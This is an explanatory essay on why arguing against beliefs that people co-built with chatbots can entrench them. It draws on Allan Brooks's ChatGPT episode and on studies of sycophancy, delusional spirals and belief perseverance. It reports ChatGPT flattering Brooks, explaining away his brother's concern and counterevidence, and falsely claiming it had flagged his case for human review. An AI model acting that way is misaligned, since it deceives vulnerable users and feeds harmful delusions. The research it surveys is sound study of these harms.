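# Why direct debate can entrench beliefs a person co-built with a chatbot

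## A belief built with a chatbot, and two ways to answer it

Some people who talk with an AI chatbot for days or weeks come to hold a false *co-built belief*, meaning a belief whose content and supporting reasons they worked out with the chatbot over many exchanges. They may believe that they have found a new theory of physics or a way to break encryption, or that the chatbot has become conscious. In a *delusional spiral*, a person's confidence in an outlandish belief keeps rising over a series of chatbot conversations. Researchers often trace such spirals to *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and praise the user whether or not the user is right.

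Relatives who notice the change often respond by arguing. People who have dealt with such cases report that arguing can fail or make matters worse, yet experiments on correcting false beliefs mostly find that factual argument works. Much of the relevant evidence comes from neighboring fields. Psychologists have tested corrections of news stories and rumors and, more recently, *debunking dialogues*, in which an AI answers a person's own stated reasons for a false belief. Other evidence comes from clinicians who treat delusions and from *exit counseling*, voluntary conversations that provide information meant to help a cult member reconsider membership. Programs for extremists distinguish *disengagement*, leaving a group or its violence, from *deradicalization*, giving up its beliefs.

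### The case of Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, a recruiter and single father in Cobourg, Ontario, had used ChatGPT for a couple of years for emails, recipes and occasional questions about his dog. On May 6, 2025, he watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, and that night he asked ChatGPT about pi. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Brooks remarked that mathematics looked like "a 2D approach to a 4D world", and the reply described the remark as "incredibly insightful". Thirty-six messages after his first question, ChatGPT's output included the line "You've just pierced the veil."

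In the resulting theory, numbers change over time and acquire new properties. Brooks had the first hunch, and ChatGPT generated the name "chronoarithmics", a list of famous problems the theory might solve, and Python code that Brooks ran without knowing what it did. He had doubts from the start, and asked how he could be making discoveries when he had not finished high school. He sent screenshots to four old friends for an outside view, and their enthusiasm encouraged him.

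Brooks later sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. His lawyers' filing, Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), gives only his side, but it reproduces dated messages from the chats. According to the complaint, he used ChatGPT for more than 300 hours over 21 days and asked for a reality check more than 50 times. On May 13 he asked whether the chatbot was stuck in a role-playing loop that existed only inside the conversation. The chatbot denied it, saying "that fight proves it's real" about his work debugging the code and sitting through late-night test runs.

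By then, according to ChatGPT's messages, the theory could break the encryption protecting banks and governments. On May 15 Brooks began sending warnings, drafted with ChatGPT's help, to the US National Security Agency, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and other bodies. According to Milton, one cryptography expert replied with some puzzles to try the theory on, then stopped responding. Nobody else replied. At first the silence made things worse. On May 17 ChatGPT's output described surveillance by a national security agency as "now probable", and Brooks started looking for agents in the line at his son's school.

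Brooks also put the theory to Gemini, Google's chatbot, but this first check failed. Gemini replied that if the theory held up, it would be the work of a mind almost without precedent, and ChatGPT's output agreed. Brooks teased ChatGPT for being such a hype man, and its joking reply comforted him briefly, but he was still uncertain. He began to cry and wrote to ChatGPT that he needed human help and that this could not be real. ChatGPT replied with more compliments. He later realized that his prompts to Gemini had been leading.

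Brooks's older brother, shocked after a visit, told him to snap out of it. On May 19 Brooks told ChatGPT that his brother thought he was manic, and that he was now playing the matter down around his brother. In a reply reprinted in the complaint, ChatGPT said his brother reacted that way because he hadn't been involved in the work. It listed reasons to think Brooks was not deluded, including that he had asked for peer review and kept questioning himself. Then it offered to help him write a simplified version of the story for his brother.

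More silence finally shook him. ChatGPT's output had moved on to a decoded message from space, and Brooks wrote to astronomers about it. Milton reports that he could understand a famous astronomer ignoring him, but he had also written to dozens of junior researchers, and none of them wanted to hear about a message from aliens. Brooks described the same turning point to NPR in *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), saying he began to lose his certainty when no one responded.

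On May 24 Brooks opened a fresh chat with Gemini and this time described the discovery neutrally, as a hypothetical. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)" and explained that a chatbot in this position was probably mirroring its user's excitement. Brooks took the objections back to ChatGPT, which at first repeated its claims. For about half an hour he copied each chatbot's replies into the other, and ChatGPT finally produced an apology for having "reinforced a narrative that felt airtight". Gold, a CNN reporter who reviewed the chats, gives the same ending in *They thought they were making technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion*.

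The chatbot's apology is weak evidence of anything. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the transcripts, which run to over a million words. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), he points out that the chatbot later told Brooks it had flagged his case for human review at OpenAI. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that the chatbot had no such function. The chatbot may have apologized simply because it was still agreeing with Brooks, who no longer held the belief.

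Brooks told NPR that he had suicidal thoughts afterwards and is now in therapy. He helped build the Human Line Project, an organization for people with similar experiences, and left his job at the end of 2025 to work for it. *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a February 2026 document from the Superior Court of California, lists his suit among several coordinated actions against OpenAI. The company has called the cases "an incredibly heartbreaking situation".

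The details of the story do not quite support the conclusion that argument fails and outside evidence succeeds. The brother attacked Brooks's state of mind, and Milton describes no relative who went through the mathematics with Brooks. The friends' outside opinion encouraged Brooks, and the first Gemini check did not change his belief. The second Gemini check, which ended the belief, consisted largely of arguments against it.

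### What makes the belief different from a rumor

Someone who reads online that a vaccine contains a microchip did little to produce that claim, which many others have seen and fact-checkers have answered. By contrast, Brooks had contributed the founding idea and watched the code run. He had also raised most of the obvious objections himself and received an answer to each. No fact-checker had written about chronoarithmics. His brother arrived late, knew none of the supporting reasons, and had to compete with a chatbot that was available at any hour and could reply to whatever he said.

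ChatGPT's messages to Brooks were also very one-sided. Adler ran OpenAI's safety classifiers, programs that flag particular behaviors in text, over one conversation containing more than 200 of these messages. The classifiers flagged about 86% of them for unwavering agreement and 91% for affirming that he was unique.

People in these episodes often seem to develop the content together with the chatbot. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people, for 60 to 90 minutes each, from an online community for people who say they have been through a spiral. Participants often began with practical tasks and drifted into building something complicated with the chatbot, such as a technical project or an expansive theory. The chatbot gave them strong validation, and some came to treat it as an "intellectual authority". Several publicized the work,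 contacted outsiders or pursued patents.

*Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, the poster for the same study (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026), groups rejecting the concerns of family members and other people nearby under "insulation from reality". The study cannot show how often this happens, because its nine participants volunteered and were looking back on something they had since come to regret. Rejecting a concern also doesn't mean becoming surer of the belief, since a person can dismiss a relative's concern and remain exactly as confident as before.

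### Errors, odd ideas and delusions

Not every co-built belief is a symptom of illness. People drop an ordinary error once they see the facts. A strongly held odd idea survives a good deal of contrary evidence and may take up years of someone's life, as with an inventor who keeps working on a perpetual motion machine. Still, the holder can usually imagine being wrong and say what would settle the matter. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual defines clinical delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence."

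The boundaries are hard to apply because delusions vary in how firmly the person holds them, how far they shape behavior and how much distress they cause. Brooks barely slept, feared surveillance and phoned security agencies, which made him look deluded. But he is a doubtful case by the manual's test of fixity, because he repeatedly asked whether any of it was real and gave the belief up in one sitting when a second chatbot contradicted it.

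Trained raters have the same difficulty. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) had pairs of raters with clinical experience code 185 reports of chatbot-related harm that the Human Line Project had collected through a web form. In the final coding, delusions were clearly present in 102 reports (55%). Before a third rater settled the disagreements, the pairs had agreed on whether delusions were present in only 71% of reports. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.52. Morrin and colleagues suggest that short, retrospective accounts often left out how convinced the person had been and whether they had tested the belief.

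This is one reason the term "AI psychosis", which newspapers popularized, is disputed. Clinicians use "psychosis" for a broader condition in which delusions occur along with hallucinations, disorganized thought and speech, and trouble functioning. A person who has only come to believe in a false discovery may have none of these other symptoms. The Stanford researchers who studied such users' chat logs prefer "AI delusions", which refers to a symptom and leaves the diagnosis open. Yang and colleagues question the word "delusion" as well, and ask for clearer terms to replace the single colloquial label for a mixed set of experiences.

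If a co-built belief is usually an error or an odd idea, experiments on correcting the general public are a fair guide to answering it. If it is usually a delusion, therapists' experience should count for more.

### What the chat logs contain

The Stanford study, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), is the largest analysis of these conversations so far. It covers 391,562 messages from 19 users in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model that Brooks used. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the team invited people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them to upload their logs. They advertised on a private social media site, in public announcements and by word of mouth. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, and journalists referred some participants.

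The researchers read samples of the logs and wrote 28 codes, each describing something a message might do. The codes fall into five groups: sycophancy, romantic or friendly attachment, delusional content, mental health, and harm to oneself or others. A language model then applied the codes to every message. In a check of 560 judgments, the model matched the human majority 78% of the time, with a kappa of 0.57. The human raters agreed with one another only slightly more, with a kappa of 0.61. Agreement was very poor on a few codes, so the percentages are best treated as rough estimates.

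The paper reports sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 80% in another. In 37.5% of its messages the chatbot ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and in 21.2% it misrepresented itself as sentient. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. About half of the logs involved a pseudoscientific theory, and about half involved discussion of whether the AI was sentient. Moore and colleagues also coded messages in which the chatbot dismissed or explained away counterevidence, and they report that chatbots sometimes did this when a user raised such evidence. A user may therefore take a relative's objection to the chatbot within minutes and come back with a rebuttal, as happened with the brother's objection.

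None of these figures gives the prevalence of delusional spirals, because every participant had reported harm and the team left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. The sample also has no comparison group of ordinary users, and praise and reflective summaries are frequent in harmless chats too. Morrin and colleagues give the same warning about their 185 self-selected reports. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of mania or psychosis, or about 560,000 people out of 800 million. NPR could not verify that estimate, and it covers signs of illness rather than false beliefs that people built with a chatbot.

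Models newer than GPT-4o also showed behaviors characteristic of a spiral in *DelusionEval* (2026), a test that had them continue real conversations from partway through. The conversations came from 18 users who had reported spirals.

### Debate and re-anchoring

*Direct debate* means telling the person that the belief is false and giving reasons against its content. A friend would have been debating Brooks directly by explaining why nothing he had run on his laptop could threaten a bank.

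*Re-anchoring* means getting the person to check the belief against evidence or people outside the conversation that produced it. The same friend might have proposed asking a cryptographer for one encrypted message, to see whether the program could read it. Re-anchoring can also happen without anyone intending it. James, a man in upstate New York who asked reporters to use only his middle name, spent nearly $1,000 on a computer to free what he took to be a sentient ChatGPT. Then he read a newspaper article about Brooks, which contained no argument about James's own chatbot. He told Gold that he recognized his own story about halfway through, and by the end he wanted to speak to a professional.

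The two approaches can overlap. Brooks's second session with Gemini was re-anchoring because he went outside the original conversation, but the session itself was a direct debate.

*Entrenchment* occurs when an attempt to correct a belief increases someone's confidence in it or resistance to later evidence against it. If Brooks had been 80% sure before his brother's visit and the visit had made him 90% sure, that would be entrenchment. If he had stayed at 80%, the attempt would only have failed. Milton's account has him more elated than ever after the episode, but ChatGPT reassured him at length in between, and nobody measured his confidence before or after, so it is unclear whether the challenge itself strengthened his belief. A *backfire effect* is the group equivalent, in which a correction raises average belief in the claim it corrects.

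Evidence against a belief also comes in two kinds. *Rebutting evidence* is evidence that the claim is false. Gemini's answer that ChatGPT could not possibly have solved the cryptographic puzzles was rebutting evidence, if Brooks trusted it. *Undercutting evidence* is evidence that the source or reasoning behind a claim is unreliable, whether or not the claim is true. Gemini also supplied some of this when it explained that ChatGPT was playing along with the story. Undercutting evidence alone cannot show that a theory is wrong, because a flatterer is sometimes right. It removes one reason for believing the theory and leaves whatever reasons the person had before the flattery began.

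How far a piece of evidence should move someone depends on its *likelihood ratio*: how probable the evidence is if the belief is true, divided by how probable it is if the belief is false. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that the belief is true divided by the probability that it is false. The rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Brooks is 90% sure of his discovery, which is odds of 9 to 1. A week passes and no agency answers his warning. He thinks silence is 10% likely if the discovery is real and 90% likely if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 1/9, so the new odds are 1 to 1 and his confidence falls to 50%. Now suppose he already believed that agencies respond to real threats with quiet surveillance. Silence then seems 90% likely either way, so the ratio is 1 and he stays at 90%.

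An objection from a relative works in the same way. In the chats that CNN reviewed, ChatGPT wrote that some people would laugh, because people always laugh at what threatens their comfort, expertise or status. If Brooks believed that, he might think his brother was 80% likely to scoff at a real breakthrough but only 40% likely to scoff at a harmless hobby. Because 80% is twice 40%, his brother's scoffing would double his odds that the breakthrough was real, from 9 to 1 to 18 to 1, and raise his confidence to about 95%.

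So a correction can weaken the same belief, leave it unchanged or strengthen it, depending on what the believer already expects critics to do. Which of these happens to real people, with which beliefs, and when?

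## How building a belief together makes it firm

By the time a relative objects, a person with a co-built belief may have spent weeks receiving what looked like evidence for it. Under the likelihood-ratio rule, this can make even someone who reasons flawlessly nearly certain. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations between a sycophantic chatbot and an ideal Bayesian, an imaginary user who always updates her confidence by that rule.

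### A flatterer and a perfect reasoner

The user is unsure about a yes-or-no question. The paper's example is whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and in the simulation they are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion. She picks it at random in proportion to her confidence, so if she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately draws two facts that bear on the question, such as two of the day's headlines.
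3. The bot mentions one fact. An impartial bot picks at random and reports truthfully. A sycophantic bot picks whatever will most raise the user's confidence in the opinion she just voiced, and makes something up if neither fact will do.
4. The user updates her confidence, and the next round begins from there.

A supportive reply makes the user more likely to voice the same opinion next time, which brings another supportive reply. This loop can make a false belief firmer even though nothing in the bot's rule favors the false answer.

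Chandra and colleagues started the user at 50% confidence that vaccines are dangerous and made each fact weak evidence. A fact points toward danger with probability 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe. Each alarming reply therefore multiplies the user's odds in favor of danger by 1.5, and each reassuring one divides them by 1.5. If she hears twelve more alarming replies than reassuring ones, her odds grow by a factor of about 130 (1.5 to the twelfth power), and her confidence rises to just over 99%. The researchers counted a catastrophic spiral whenever the user reached 99% confidence in the false answer within 100 rounds. They ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy, from a bot that never flatters to one that always does.

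Spirals almost never happened with an impartial bot, but they were significantly more common when even one reply in ten was sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users became convinced of the false answer and half of the true one, depending on which opinion they happened to voice first. Chandra and colleagues cite measured sycophancy rates of roughly 50% to 70% in leading real models. They also tested a bot that made up claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused some spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic bot at every level.

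Stopping the bot from lying made spirals rarer in the simulation but didn't end them, because a truthful bot can still choose which facts to report. Since vaccines are safe, each fact has a 2/5 chance of looking alarming, so an impartial bot reports an alarming fact 40% of the time. A truthful but sycophantic bot with two facts to choose from has at least one alarming fact 64% of the time, and it reports one whenever it can to a user who has just said that vaccines are dangerous. If she says they are safe, she hears an alarming fact only 16% of the time. Once she is more than about 71% sure of the danger, the bot's average reply makes her surer, even though everything it tells her is true. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), which builds on this work with different mathematics, also finds a critical threshold beyond which sycophantic feedback amplifies the view a person started with.

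Chandra and colleagues then tried warning the user. The warned user knows that the bot may be sycophantic but not how often, so she estimates its sycophancy from its replies while trying to answer the question. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still significantly more common than with an impartial bot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the rate fell because a bot that agrees with nearly everything is easy to recognize as sycophantic. Warned users did worse with a bot that flattered them using selected truths than with one that lied, presumably because selective truth is harder to detect. Brooks also suspected at times that ChatGPT was flattering him, but he continued the conversation.

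The simulated user hears only from the bot, and the researchers chose plausible numbers without fitting them to real people, so the rates don't predict how many chatbot users will spiral. The simulation is more useful for showing why a critic would struggle to change the user's mind. Suppose she has reached 99.2% confidence after those twelve extra alarming replies, and her brother now offers one reassuring fact as strong as any one of them. Her confidence drops to 98.9%. She has updated correctly, but to him it would look as though she hadn't listened.

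### Who influences whom in real chats

The simulation assumes that the chatbot changes the user's beliefs. But chatbots may mostly echo delusions that would have developed anyway, much as people in earlier decades built delusions around radio and television. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities using 390,447 messages from 19 people in the Stanford chat-log research.

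A language model flagged 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion. The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which every delusional message makes later ones more likely, by an amount that fades with each turn. Influence can run from the person to the chatbot, from the chatbot to the person, and from each of them to their own later messages. The model estimates the strength of each path and its half-life, the number of turns before half of the influence fades.

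| Path of influence | Strength of one message | Half-life in turns | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to person | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Person to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The strengths and averages are in log-odds, a scale on which adding 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7.

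Mehta and colleagues' model fitted the logs much worse when they removed the chatbot's influence on the person, which is evidence that the chatbot did more than echo the person. A person's delusional message had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot's next replies. The chatbot's effect on the person started out weaker but faded more slowly, and after about two turns it was the larger effect. Half of it was still gone in less than one turn, but the influence built up because the chatbots often sent another delusional message before the effect of the last one had worn off.

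The chatbot's influence on its own later messages was the largest on average. For about a quarter of chatbot messages, the chatbot's earlier output had raised the odds of another delusional message at least sevenfold. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps going after the person sets it spinning. In these logs, consistency with what the chatbot had already written seems to have mattered more than sycophancy, which public discussion has mostly blamed.

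An experiment that tried to make people deluded would be unethical, so the study relies on the timing of messages. It tests whether a chatbot's delusional messages help predict the person's later ones, beyond what the person's own earlier messages predict. A change of topic, for example, could produce the same pattern. When a conversation moves from dinner plans to a person's secret theory, both sides' messages will start to be labelled delusional at about the same time.

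The labels are also noisy, since human raters agreed with only about two-thirds of the delusional labels on users' messages. A message that endorses a belief doesn't show how firmly the writer holds it, so the model measures the persistence of talk, which may or may not reflect conviction. Mehta and colleagues did not model what happened when a chatbot refused or corrected a user.

### Explanations that outlive their evidence

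If Chandra's ideal user finds out that the bot invented all its replies to please her, she should go back to 50%, because none of them counts as evidence any more. This discovery is the strongest kind of undercutting evidence, but real people don't always respond to it this way.

In *Perseverance of Social Theories* (1980), Anderson, Lepper and Ross gave Stanford students two case studies of firefighters, one successful and one unsuccessful, along with each man's answers to a test of risk-taking. Half of the students read that the successful man took risks and the unsuccessful one avoided them. The other half read the reverse. In the first experiment, all the students wrote a page explaining the connection they had found. The researchers then told two-thirds of them that the team had made up key information in the case studies, that other students had read the opposite, and that nobody on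 the team knew the true relationship. On average, these students' theories weakened only slightly, by an amount too small to be statistically significant.

The second experiment, with 60 students, tested whether writing the explanation mattered. Some students wrote an explanation before learning that the cases were fictitious, some learned this without having written anything, and the rest wrote nothing and never learned it. All of them then predicted how often successful and failed firefighters would choose the risky option on new questions. Among students who never learned the truth, the two opposing camps' predictions differed by 81 percentage points. Learning the truth shrank the gap to 36 points for those who had written nothing, but only to 68 points for those who had written an explanation. The exact sizes are unreliable because each group had only ten students, and on another of the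 three measures the effect of writing was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

Anderson and colleagues think that an explanation, once formed, no longer depends on the evidence that prompted it. A student who has worked out that saving lives sometimes takes a willingness to run into burning buildings will still find that plausible after the case study is discredited. The students understood and believed the debriefing but considered it irrelevant to what firefighters are really like. One worried that the experiment would fail, thinking nobody could come to believe the opposite. In the abstract of a later paper, *Argument availability as a mediator of social theory perseverance*, Anderson and New suggest that belief depends on which causal arguments come to mind most readily.

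The students may have had some reason to keep their beliefs, since thinking about the job may have reminded them of real considerations that still hold without the fictitious cases. But the theory each student explained was assigned at random, and two opposite theories can't both be correct.

Someone who has spent weeks with a chatbot working out why numbers might change over time has many explanations for such changes. Telling this person that the chatbot flatters everyone gives them a reason to distrust its praise, but they still have the explanations. This extrapolates from findings on students who wrote one page alone about a subject they hardly cared about. Those findings also show persistence rather than entrenchment, because the debriefed students moved toward the truth, but not far enough.

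People can be convinced by reasons they produce themselves, even without any evidence to start with, which psychologists call self-persuasion. Anderson and colleagues cite a 1977 study by Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz in which explaining a hypothetical event in someone's life made that event seem more likely. Chatbots often invite this kind of exercise. In the Stanford logs, Moore and colleagues found that chatbots commonly rephrased and extended what users said. In one exchange, the chatbot responded to a passing thought about stillness and sentience by proposing to explore the idea more deeply. But if the chatbot then does most of the explaining, it is unclear whether the explanation affects users like a reason they produced themselves or like an ordinary message from someone else.

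### Whether the belief feels like one's own

People may hold a co-built belief more firmly partly because it feels like their own. The IKEA effect, named after the company whose furniture customers assemble themselves, is the tendency to overvalue what one has made. According to research summarized in *Can IKEA effect promote empathy for agents?* (2023), people who set up a robot themselves tend to rate it more favorably, partly because it feels like theirs and partly because they feel they have accomplished something. The effect appears in children from about age five, but at that age it did not depend on how much effort they had put in, and feelings of ownership alone could not explain it. So even for physical objects, it isn't settled why people place more value on what they make.

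It is unclear whether this also applies to a theory someone has built with a chatbot. No experiment seems to have measured whether people feel they own a belief they developed with an AI, or whether that feeling makes them harder to persuade. The nearest evidence is about writing, and much of it suggests that this does not apply.

Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, had people write short stories alone or by prompting an AI. The longer the prompt, the more participants felt the story was theirs, probably because they had thought harder about the plot. In a follow-up with 29 participants, Joshi and Vogel (2026), in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, made short prompts tedious to submit by requiring people to hold down a button or keep moving a slider unless they wrote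 more. Participants wrote longer prompts and felt more ownership. In a second experiment, the software also suggested ways to expand the prompt, which made prompts even longer but did not further increase ownership.

Feeling that a text is one's own is also different from claiming to be its author. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes earlier research in which people were willing to claim authorship of AI-assisted content they did not feel they owned. They also felt less ownership of poems than of emails.

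Brooks would be hard to place in these studies. His weeks of messages resemble a very long prompt, but ChatGPT generated most of the content. Perhaps someone in his position feels that the original hunch is theirs and the equations are not. If so, a critic could take apart the equations without causing offense and would meet resistance only when questioning the hunch. But the chatbot's praise may also make the user feel that the equations are theirs, by giving them the credit. These ideas are guesses that still need to be tested.

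### Experiments on sycophancy and certainty

Researchers have tested more directly whether a sycophantic chatbot makes people surer of what they already think, though only in conversations lasting minutes.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, begin with a model much like Chandra's. In their model, the user tells the chatbot a hypothesis, the chatbot responds with examples that fit it, and the user mistakes these for a fair sample of the world. Batista and Griffiths prove that rational users in this position would, on average, get no closer to the truth, while each would grow more confident in whichever hypothesis they started with.

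An experiment with 557 people tested this idea using an old puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them. A typical guess is that the numbers go up by two, but the rule was that all three are even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. After each of the first two rounds, they received a new sequence from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. One group received sequences that fitted their guess, and another received random even numbers. A third group received sequences that the model chose without special instructions.

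Among participants given random sequences, 29.5% found the rule. Only 5.9% of those using the unmodified model found it, yet that group's confidence rose by 5.4 points on average. Its results were statistically equivalent to those of the group given sequences designed to confirm their guesses, where 8.4% found the rule and confidence rose by 9.5 points. But a rise of 5.4 points is small. Most of the difference in confidence between the unmodified-model and random-sequence groups comes from a 56.8-point drop in the random-sequence group, and 16% of that group left without giving a final rating. The participants also had little reason to care about the rule.

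The puzzle suggests that a chatbot can mislead people through the examples it selects, even without praising them. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) came to a similar conclusion about politics. In three experiments with 3,285 people, brief chats with a sycophantic model made participants' political attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chats with a disagreeable model had the opposite effect. The one-sided facts drove the change in attitudes, and the validation mainly made the chats more enjoyable. Participants considered the sycophantic model unbiased and the disagreeable one highly biased.

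Detail also mattered in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), a preregistered experiment on factual claims and opinions. Its 304 participants changed their beliefs most after detailed replies in a moderately confident tone. Highly confident replies also shifted how strongly people held a belief, but led fewer of them to change sides.

The largest effects on conviction come from studies of quarrels. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from an internet forum, as the person forum members had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or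 critical chatbot for eight turns. Participants who received agreement rated themselves as more in the right than those who received criticism, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the live chats. People trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI, but it changed their judgment just as much.

Cheng's experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement. The difference could therefore arise because flattery made people surer, criticism made them less sure, or both. The same uncertainty applies to the political experiments. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) note in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard models on political attitudes, and only some effects of models made explicitly sycophantic or the opposite.

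Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment is the strongest evidence against a general effect. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then they either chatted with an AI or went straight to the decision, a comparison that Cheng's study lacks. The chatbot was sycophantic and offered 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Even so, it brought people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the chatbot to drive these people apart.

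A chatbot instructed to be even more sycophantic weakened this moderating effect, but it still did not push people further apart than having no chat at all. This is probably because the chatbot also brought up facts and considerations that people had overlooked, and these outweighed the flattery. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate.

These results make it hard to argue that talking to a sycophantic chatbot normally hardens people's views. They are weaker evidence about spirals, because the participants were making ordinary choices about which a chatbot has plenty of useful information, and they had not spent weeks developing an idea of their own. In a long conversation, the chatbot's replies may also come to depend more on what it has already written and less on anything that might count against it, as Mehta's logs suggest. Testing this would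 take a far longer experiment than any of these.

Conlon and Schwardmann found that participants who chatted with the ordinary AI became more confident that they had made the best decision, even as their choices moved away from their first leaning. A relative who sounds surer after talking to a chatbot may therefore be less attached to the idea they brought to it.

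## How an argument can leave the believer more certain

An argument against a belief usually lowers the believer's confidence a little or makes no difference, but psychologists have found or proposed several ways it might raise it. The experiments described here dealt with matters such as university policy, health advice and made-up diseases. None involved a co-built belief, so applying them to someone like Brooks is an inference. Reporters and researchers have documented people with co-built beliefs taking an objection back to the chatbot for an answer, but nobody measured their confidence before and after.

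### Surviving a strong attack

In experiments published in 2002, the psychologists Tormala and Petty asked students to argue against a message supporting a policy they disliked, a comprehensive exam at their own university. Some students believed the message's reasons were compelling, and others believed they were weak. Neither group was persuaded. But students who thought they had resisted a strong case became more certain of their opinion, while those who thought the case was weak were only as certain as before.

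Tormala and Petty argue that people draw conclusions about their beliefs from noticing that they have resisted an argument. Someone who resists a good argument takes this as a sign of being right, but resisting a poor one proves little because a better one might have succeeded. The students who resisted a supposedly strong message were also harder to persuade later, so the effect meets both parts of the definition of entrenchment.

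*Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* (2023) describes a similar result with 241 students who favored drug testing for welfare recipients. They all read the same three arguments against it, labeled as either the strongest or the weakest available, and wrote down their thoughts. A computer then falsely told some students that their thoughts had refuted the message very well. Their certainty averaged 7.0 on a nine-point scale if the arguments were labeled strong and 6.1 if they were labeled weak. The label made almost no difference for the other students, who were falsely told that their thoughts had supported their own opinion well. The researchers measured certainty only at the end, so the gap could reflect a fall after "weak" arguments instead of a rise after "strong" ones. The pattern was the same in a second experiment with 287 people and a different topic.

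Resisting an argument can also make people less certain. In another experiment on the exam policy, Tormala and Petty had a computer program give students made-up feedback on how their counterarguments compared with other students'. Students who were told their counterarguments were weak kept their opinion but became less certain of it, and their opinion became less predictive of what they said they would do about the policy. A relative whose arguments seem to have failed may therefore have weakened the belief without either person noticing. Tormala and Petty also describe experiments by Rucker and Petty in which people who tried and failed to resist a very compelling message ended up more certain of their new view than people who were equally persuaded without trying to resist.

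This research suggests that Brooks's brother did little harm by telling him to snap out of it, because he gave Brooks no strong argument to resist. A cryptographer with a serious objection would have been a greater risk if Brooks thought he had answered it. In later experiments, Tormala and Petty found that certainty rose only when the message came from an expert, and mainly among people who thought hard about it. Someone absorbed in their own theory probably thinks hard about objections to it.

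A chatbot that praises a user's reply to a skeptic also does much the same thing as the computer program in the exam experiment. In that experiment, though, praise only kept the students as certain as they already were. Tormala and Petty suggest this was because the students were already near the top of the scale and the message was only moderately strong.

### Weak objections as practice

In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire proposed that a weak attack on a belief can act like a vaccine, because answering it easily leaves the person more able and more motivated to answer a serious one. McGuire tested this on beliefs that hardly anyone disputes, such as the value of brushing teeth after meals. People who first read weak objections together with refutations held on to the belief better under a later attack than people who met the attack unprepared. Reading only arguments in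 favor of the belief gave little protection.

Teachers and health campaigners use inoculation to protect beliefs they consider sound. A textbook published by eCampusOntario gives the example of Magritte, who hears why her friends might want her to smoke so that she can prepare her replies. A relative who raises a poor objection to a co-built belief might accidentally give the believer the same kind of practice.

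Brooks already had some practice answering objections because he had raised some himself. According to Michigan Public (2026), when he pointed out that he hadn't graduated from high school, ChatGPT's output described this as an advantage that gave him "a unique perspective". If his brother had later told him that people without a degree don't make mathematical discoveries, Brooks would have had an answer ready. He might have used the same answer on a mathematician who had looked at the theory and found it empty.

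McGuire's experiments differ from this situation in two ways. His participants received a refutation with each objection, whereas a relative supplies only the objection, so the believer or the chatbot has to supply the refutation. His participants had also never needed to defend the value of brushing their teeth, so a little practice could help them a lot. Brooks had spent weeks answering doubts about chronoarithmics, so one more weak objection may have taught him nothing new.

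Tormala and Petty found that weak attacks leave certainty unchanged. This is consistent with inoculation theory, because someone can get better at answering objections without becoming surer of the belief. But they point out that the theory can't explain why some people who resist an argument become less certain.

### Pressure and the freedom to decide

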